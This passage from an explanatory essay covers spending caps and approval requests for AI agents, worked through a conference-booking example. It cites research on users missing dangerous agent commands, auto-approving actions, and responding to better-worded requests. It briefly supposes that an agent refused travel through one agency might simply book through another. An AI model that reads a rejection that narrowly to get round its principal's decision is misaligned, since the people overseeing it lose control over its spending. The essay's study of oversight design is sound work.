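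This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan presents it as a model, not a finding about real people. The model also leaves out a problem that Anthropic's testers had: they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often would not have fixed that, so the requests must also be easier to judge.

A cap that makes an agent ask too often may also lead people to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking.

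Experienced users partly make up for this by watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting works better for programming, where people can undo many mistakes, than for non-refundable bookings.

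Agents also stop to ask on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A cap needs a separate trigger because an agent that is certain which travel agency to use can still take the total over $10,000. The software that keeps the total should therefore hold any payment that would exceed the cap until the principal answers.

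### What the agent should tell its principal

The travel booking triggers the conference question, although it is the cheapest of the six purchases and nothing is wrong with it. If the agent had booked the travel first and the venue last, the venue would have triggered the question. A request to approve $2,500 for travel would therefore leave out what the company has to decide, which is whether to risk $11,000 on one conference.

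Hossain and colleagues recommend that a request repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined consequence and let the reader check each claim. Such a request might read:

> You set a limit of $10,000 on the loss from any one event. If the conference were cancelled now, you would lose $8,500, because the venue ($4,500) and meals ($4,000) are non-refundable. Paying the travel agency $2,500, which is also non-refundable, would raise that loss to $11,000. The contracts are attached. You can accept a loss of up to $11,000 for this conference, pay $400 more for fully refundable travel, or stop further bookings for it.

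The researchers tested a similar design on 80 volunteers. People approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they also saw the exact details, the original restriction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when a statement of the combined consequence was added. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The fuller request also took people 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and they approved slightly fewer harmless requests. A company can handle a few such requests a month, but not one for every purchase.

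The choices matter because a plain "no" is ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. If the company refused the travel without saying which it meant, the agent might book through another agency.

Even a clear request comes late if the company has already paid $8,500 for a venue and meals. The agent should preferably ask before it books the venue, and show the cost of the whole conference. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so this does not prove that people read plans more carefully, but the company loses much less by rejecting a plan than by abandoning a half-booked conference. If the company approves the plan at $11,000, the agent doesn't need to ask about the conference again unless the total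 would exceed that amount.

The agent may be able to avoid the question about hosting. If a host that doesn't depend on P charges the same as R, buying from that host keeps the possible loss from P's failure at $7,500.
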